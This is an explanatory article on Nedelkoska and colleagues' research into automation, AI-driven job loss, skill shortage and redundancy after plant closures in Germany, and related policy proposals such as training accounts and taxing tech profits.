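Quintini told an audience in 2019 that fears of mass technological unemployment were likely exaggerated. Nedelkoska, however, writes in a recent essay for the Complexity Science Hub that bold predictions about AI and work are "likely not exaggerated". She offers no new estimate of the share of jobs at risk.

Her argument is mostly about timing. Earlier technologies destroyed jobs and created others, and governments had to help people move between them. AI is spreading faster than electricity or the internet did, and together with robots it can do a wider range of tasks. If the change is fast enough, many jobs could disappear before new ones replace them, and the new jobs may require skills that the people who lost the old ones don't have.

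Some of her proposals follow from the training gap she and Quintini found. Taxes make up nearly 35% of the cost of labor in the average OECD country, and she would put some of that money into individual training accounts to cover courses and living expenses during them. France already has accounts that pay for courses. They would help a packer whose employer sees no point in training him, if he knows about the account and can find a course worth taking. She is also interested in subsidies for technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, but she concedes that companies could easily claim this about any technology.

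For a more extreme case, in which machines do most of the work for a time, she suggests that governments take a public stake in AI, much as Norway has done with its oil. The money could pay for child care, elder care and other work that markets undervalue. In *AI has entered the workforce*, published in *Nature* in June, Nedelkoska (2026) argues that welfare states that depend on taxing salaries will need a fundamental redesign as machines replace human labor. The subtitle includes a call for governments to "tax tech profits, not people".

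In the essay she had explained that governments usually subsidize new technology rather than tax it because countries that adopt it slowly lose business to those that adopt it quickly. A tax on profits is less likely to slow adoption than a tax on each machine, since a company pays it only if the machine makes money. But governments would still have to stop companies from moving those profits abroad.

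## What happens to workers who have to change occupation?

Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated how many jobs machines could probably do, but not what would happen to the people who lost them. Nedelkoska had already been studying that question with Frank Neffke, her colleague at both the Growth Lab and the Complexity Science Hub. His papers in Harvard CID's *Fellow & Graduate Student Working Papers* series examine how workers move between industries and how coworkers complement each other.

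Nedelkoska's main study of the subject, *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (2023), followed German workers for up to 15 years after their workplaces closed. She wrote it with Neffke and Simon Wiederhold, her coauthor from Jena. A first version came out in 2015, and *Research Policy* published the final one in 2024.

Job displacement means losing a job for reasons unrelated to the worker's performance, here because a factory, shop, office or other establishment closes. Economists like to study closures because they affect good and bad workers alike, whereas a person who is fired may have been bad at the job and a person who quits probably has a better offer.

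Earlier studies had found that displaced workers still earned 10 to 15% less than expected 15 years after losing their jobs. But ten years after displacement, a quarter of the Germans in the study earned over 17% less than expected, while another quarter were less than 4% below their expected pay or had no loss. Neffke and colleagues suspected that much of this variation depended on how well people's old skills fitted their new jobs.

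### Measuring moves up and down

Economists had usually described each occupation as a list of skill levels and measured the distance between two lists. That distance is the same in both directions, even though moving one way can differ from moving the other. For example, professional negotiators use much the same skills as salespeople, but at a higher level. A salesperson who becomes a negotiator therefore has a lot to learn, while a negotiator who becomes a salesperson has little to learn but stops using much of what they know.

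Neffke and colleagues therefore replaced the single distance with two measures, skill shortage and skill redundancy, both in years of schooling. A worker who changes occupation can have a shortage of skills that only the new occupation requires and, at the same time, redundant skills that only the old one used.

They measured skills using only the 2005/2006 wave of the German survey Nedelkoska had used to study codifiable tasks, which covered 20,000 workers in 263 occupations. They took 46 questions about tasks and knowledge, such as whether people often repair things or need expert legal knowledge, and calculated the share of workers in each occupation who said yes. Many of the questions overlap, so they used factor analysis, which combines answers that tend to go together. This gave five broad skills: managerial and cognitive, scientific, technical, sales and negotiation, and medical. They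 dropped two other factors, for security work and time pressure, because occupations that scored high on them did not require more schooling.

To add up different skills, they needed a common unit. They estimated how much schooling went with each skill:

*S* = α + β₁*f*₁ + … + β₅*f*₅ + γ*d* + ε

where *S* is the average years of schooling and training in an occupation, each *f* is the occupation's score on one skill, and *d* measures unpleasant working conditions. Each β is the number of years of schooling that goes with one more standard deviation of that skill. Neffke and colleagues included *d* because some skills are common in noisy or dirty jobs, and they didn't want to confuse the skill with the noise. One standard deviation of cognitive skill came to about 1.5 years, scientific skill to 1.2 and medical skill to 0.3. Technical and sales skills came to only about 0.1 each.

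With these weights, and with *f* for the old occupation and *f*′ for the new one, the two measures are

redundancy = Σβ(*f* − *f*′), summed over the skills the old occupation uses more

shortage = Σβ(*f*′ − *f*), summed over the skills the new occupation uses more

Neffke and colleagues write shortage as a negative number, but the size is the same.

Suppose work requires only two skills, planning and caring, and a unit of planning takes 1.5 years to learn while a unit of caring takes half a year. Anna is a carer in a nursing home, which requires one unit of planning and two of caring. Peter manages the home, which requires two units of planning and one of caring. If Anna becomes a manager, she has a skill shortage of 1.5 years and a skill redundancy of 0.5 years. If Peter becomes a carer, he has a shortage of 0.5 years and a redundancy of 1.5 years. The straight-line distance between their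 occupations is about 1.4 units whichever of them moves.

Neffke and colleagues sorted moves into four types by whether the shortage and redundancy were above or below their medians (0.7 and 0.6 years, respectively). Anna's move is upskilling because her shortage is high and her redundancy is low. Peter's is downskilling because his shortage is low and his redundancy is high. A move is reskilling if both are high and lateral if both are low.

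| Type of move | Most common example | Average shortage | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upskilling | Salesperson to office clerk | 1.9 years | 0.2 years |
| Downskilling | Office clerk to salesperson | 0.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Reskilling | Office clerk to social worker | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Lateral | Typist to office clerk | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |

The cutoffs occasionally produce odd results. Moving from typist to office clerk counts as lateral, but the reverse move counts as downskilling, because the gap between the two occupations is between 0.6 and 0.7 years. Most classifications held up when Neffke and colleagues repeated the sorting 1,000 times to allow for error in their weights. On average, 7.4% of occupation pairs changed type, and almost none switched between upskilling and downskilling.

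### The workers and their twins

The career records came from a 2% sample of people in Germany's social security system between 1975 and 2010. Among the some 1.6 million people in the sample, Neffke and colleagues found about 25,000 who were displaced by a closure and met their criteria, which included at least two years in the same occupation. They also counted as displaced those who left in the year before a closure, since the best workers often leave first.

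They then looked for a "statistical twin" for each displaced worker, someone whose workplace had not closed. The twin had to have the same occupation, education level, sex and broad sector, and to live in the same part of Germany, East or West. Among those who qualified, they chose the person most similar in age, experience and earlier pay. They found twins for 12,160 of the displaced workers, a little under half.

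The cost of displacement is the difference between the change in a displaced worker's earnings and the change in the twin's. If the worker's annual pay falls from €30,000 to €28,000 while the twin's rises from €30,000 to €31,000, the cost is €3,000: the €2,000 drop in pay plus the €1,000 raise the worker missed.

Almost 65% of the displaced workers were in East Germany, compared with 28% of workers in the whole sample. East German employment fell by nearly a third in the decade after reunification, so many of these people were looking for work in an unusually bad market. Their losses may be larger than those of workers displaced in West Germany in an ordinary year.

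### Who recovered, and who didn't

About 25% of displaced workers changed occupation right after the closure, compared with fewer than 3% of their twins. Displaced workers were thus nearly nine times as likely to change occupation. Neffke and colleagues report that displacement made a change 11 to 12 times as likely, but their figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

Over the 15 years after displacement, workers who changed occupation lost an average of about €4,800 a year, or 16.5% of their earlier earnings, while those who stayed in their occupation lost about €2,700, or 8.7%. Most of the gap arose early, with switchers losing 40% in the first year and stayers 11.6%. Switchers took nine years to catch up with stayers.

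The direction of the move mattered even more. Downskillers earned 22.4% less over the 15 years, while upskillers earned 8.9% less, about the same loss as people who hadn't changed occupation. Upskillers were the only group to recover fully, after about seven years, and downskillers were still behind after 15. The two groups worked about the same number of days, so the difference was in their daily pay.

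Upskillers may have done better because they had to learn. The share with a university-level degree rose from 6.2% to 9% within three years of displacement, while their twins' share barely changed. Fewer than 3% gained a degree, so degrees can't explain most of the recovery, but many others may have taken courses that the records don't show.

Two results are harder to explain by skill mismatch. Reskillers, who had to replace much of what they knew, did no worse than lateral switchers, whose new occupations were very similar to their old ones. Neffke and colleagues suggest that learning new skills made up for leaving old ones unused. Lateral switchers also lost 45% of their earnings in the first year, about as much as downskillers, even though their mismatch amounted to only a few months of schooling. The measure may underestimate what some lateral switchers gave up. A mechanic who loses two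 standard deviations of technical skill has a measured redundancy of only about three months of schooling, though that skill may have been most of what his employer paid him for.

People who stayed in their occupation also lost money. Some of them had probably worked for companies that paid unusually well, and others may have taken a poor offer because they couldn't afford to keep looking. A closure also breaks up teams. In *Skill Mismatch and Skill Transferability*, Nedelkoska and Neffke (2019) discuss a growing literature that treats skills as partly a feature of groups. If a machinist is productive because she works with a particular toolmaker, she loses that advantage when the factory closes, even if she finds another job as a machinist.

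Few people went back to their old kind of work. Fifteen years later, upskillers, downskillers and reskillers were still further from the skills of their original occupation than their twins. The gap shrank, but mainly because the twins had also moved away from that occupation.

### Did the mismatch cause the losses?

Workers have some choice about what they do after their factory closes, though not about the closure itself. If more capable people tend to become upskillers, they might have recovered well in any job. To test this, Neffke and colleagues reweighted the groups to make them alike. For example, 33% of upskillers were women, compared with 27% of downskillers, so they gave female downskillers more weight until the shares matched. They did the same for age, education, experience, earlier pay, pay growth and several other characteristics.

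The gap between upskillers and downskillers hardly changed. The gap between stayers and switchers grew, because switchers would have lost 22% more if they had resembled stayers. People may have switched partly because they had less to lose. Neffke and colleagues conclude that most of the variation reflects skill mismatch rather than differences between the workers. They add that unobserved characteristics would have to matter far more than age, experience and past wages to overturn this conclusion.

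That argument is reasonable, but the test comparing upskillers with downskillers is weaker than it looks. As Neffke and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups already had similar recorded characteristics, so reweighting had little to change. The weights also did not correct a difference in relative pay. Two years before displacement, upskillers earned 5% more than their twins in the same occupation, while downskillers earned 7% less than theirs. The two groups' average pay was nearly equal only because downskillers came from better-paid occupations. Upskillers may therefore have been unusually good at their old jobs, and downskillers less so. Comparing each worker's pay with their own earlier pay removes the initial difference, but not a difference in how well people would have adapted.

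A better test would use a chance influence on which jobs people take, such as where their former coworkers work. Other economists have done this for moves between industries. This approach requires records of all German workers, because a 2% sample leaves out most of a person's coworkers.

### Is schooling the right unit?

In *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020), researchers who build tools for career changers call the asymmetry of the measure a clear improvement, but think it "questionable" to use years of education and training as the only proxy for how complex a skill is. They prefer to compare occupations, or even individuals, by the skills employers ask for in job ads. Their system predicted with 76% accuracy which moves people made between occupations.

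Neffke and colleagues chose schooling mainly to avoid using wages. If they had defined a move "up" as a move to a better-paid occupation, they would have found only that people who move up earn more. Years of schooling also describe how demanding a move is in terms that a worker or a government can understand. The survey counted up to seven periods of later training as well as formal education.

These are good reasons, but using schooling only partly avoids the circularity, because occupations that need more education usually pay more. An office clerk who becomes a salesperson may earn less because sales work pays less, whether or not she still uses her old skills. The low value placed on technical skill is another drawback, especially in a sample where nearly half of the displaced workers came from manufacturing, construction, farming or mining. Job ads may help predict which moves people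 are likely to make, but 76% accuracy at predicting moves doesn't measure how much those moves will cost workers.

*Skill vs Education Types of Labour Mismatch and Their Association with Earnings* (2026) gives some further reason for caution, since it finds that education-based and skill-based measures of mismatch consistently diverge. But it compares workers with their own jobs, whereas Neffke and colleagues compare pairs of occupations based on what people do in them. The date of their survey may be a bigger problem, because they used skill profiles from 2005/2006 to judge moves made as early as the 1970s. Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026), in *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, found that digital technology brought some pairs of occupations closer together during the 2010s and pushed others apart. Similarly, typists and office clerks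 may have been less alike in 1980 than the 2006 survey suggests.

### When the neighboring occupations are at risk too

After most closures, a worker can look for the same kind of job elsewhere, and three-quarters of the displaced Germans found one. Automation can make this search harder because it may reduce demand for an occupation everywhere at once.

Nedelkoska and Neffke took up this problem with Dario Diodato, who had worked with Neffke on why industries cluster in the same places. In *Is Our Human Capital General Enough to Withstand the Current Wave of Technological Change?* (2018), they start with the encouraging finding that many occupations use the same knowledge, skills and abilities, even though the tasks people do with them differ. Few occupations involve booking flights, for example, but a travel agent's ability to explain complicated choices is useful in many. People should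 therefore be able to move to a wider range of occupations than a list of their tasks suggests.

Nedelkoska and colleagues also find, discouragingly, that the occupations at risk of automation are concentrated among those that need similar knowledge, skills and abilities. If software replaces payroll clerks and bank tellers as well as bookkeepers, a bookkeeper loses her easiest alternatives along with her job. They find that workers in these occupations make bigger changes in skills when they switch occupation, and are more likely to be unemployed. The unemployment may have other causes too, since people in high-risk jobs tend to have less education.

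Other researchers found a similar pattern in *What you do at work matters* (2020). They placed occupations on a map of related jobs, where those at high risk of automation were strongly separated from those at low risk. Workers in polluting occupations, who may lose their jobs in the shift to a green economy, had better prospects of changing occupation. The map used Frey and Osborne's estimates of automation risk, so it could look different with newer estimates.

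Some people may also have to make a bigger change than others in the same occupation. Freund (2025) projects that, as language models take over tasks in office and administrative work, people who specialize in processing information will leave and earn less, while those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others will stay and earn more. When skills are averaged over an occupation, all of its workers appear to have the same options.

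### What could governments do?

Neffke and colleagues were surprised that even in Germany, with its large labor market and well-developed adult education, staying in the same occupation seemed to be the best way to protect lifetime earnings. For people who can't stay, they emphasized avoiding downskilling and proposed help with training, job search and moving.

They want training to continue throughout a career, and cite Singapore's SkillsFuture program, which gives adults an account to spend on courses, much like the accounts Nedelkoska later proposed. Workers who start training before a closure have more time to prepare for an upskilling move than those who have just lost their salary. But the study didn't test whether training leads people who would otherwise have downskilled to upskill instead.

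Better information might be cheaper. A displaced clerk may take a job in a shop because she doesn't know which other occupations would use her skills. Neffke and colleagues suggest more online job postings and career counseling, and the Complexity Science Hub's summary of the study adds that employment agencies could offer counseling frequently. The researchers' measures could help a counselor find jobs that would use most of the clerk's skills. The OECD paper *Moving Between Jobs* (2018) had already applied the 2015 version of these measures to 127 groups of occupations in 31 countries, to estimate how much training people would need to move from one to another.

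Their last proposal, helping people move to where the suitable jobs are, has the most direct evidence. They cite a 2017 evaluation of a German program that paid moving costs for unemployed people who took jobs in distant regions. The program helped participants find jobs that matched their skills better, paid more and lasted longer. Help with moving would probably do more for a metalworker whose local factory has closed than for a bookkeeper whose occupation is shrinking in every city.
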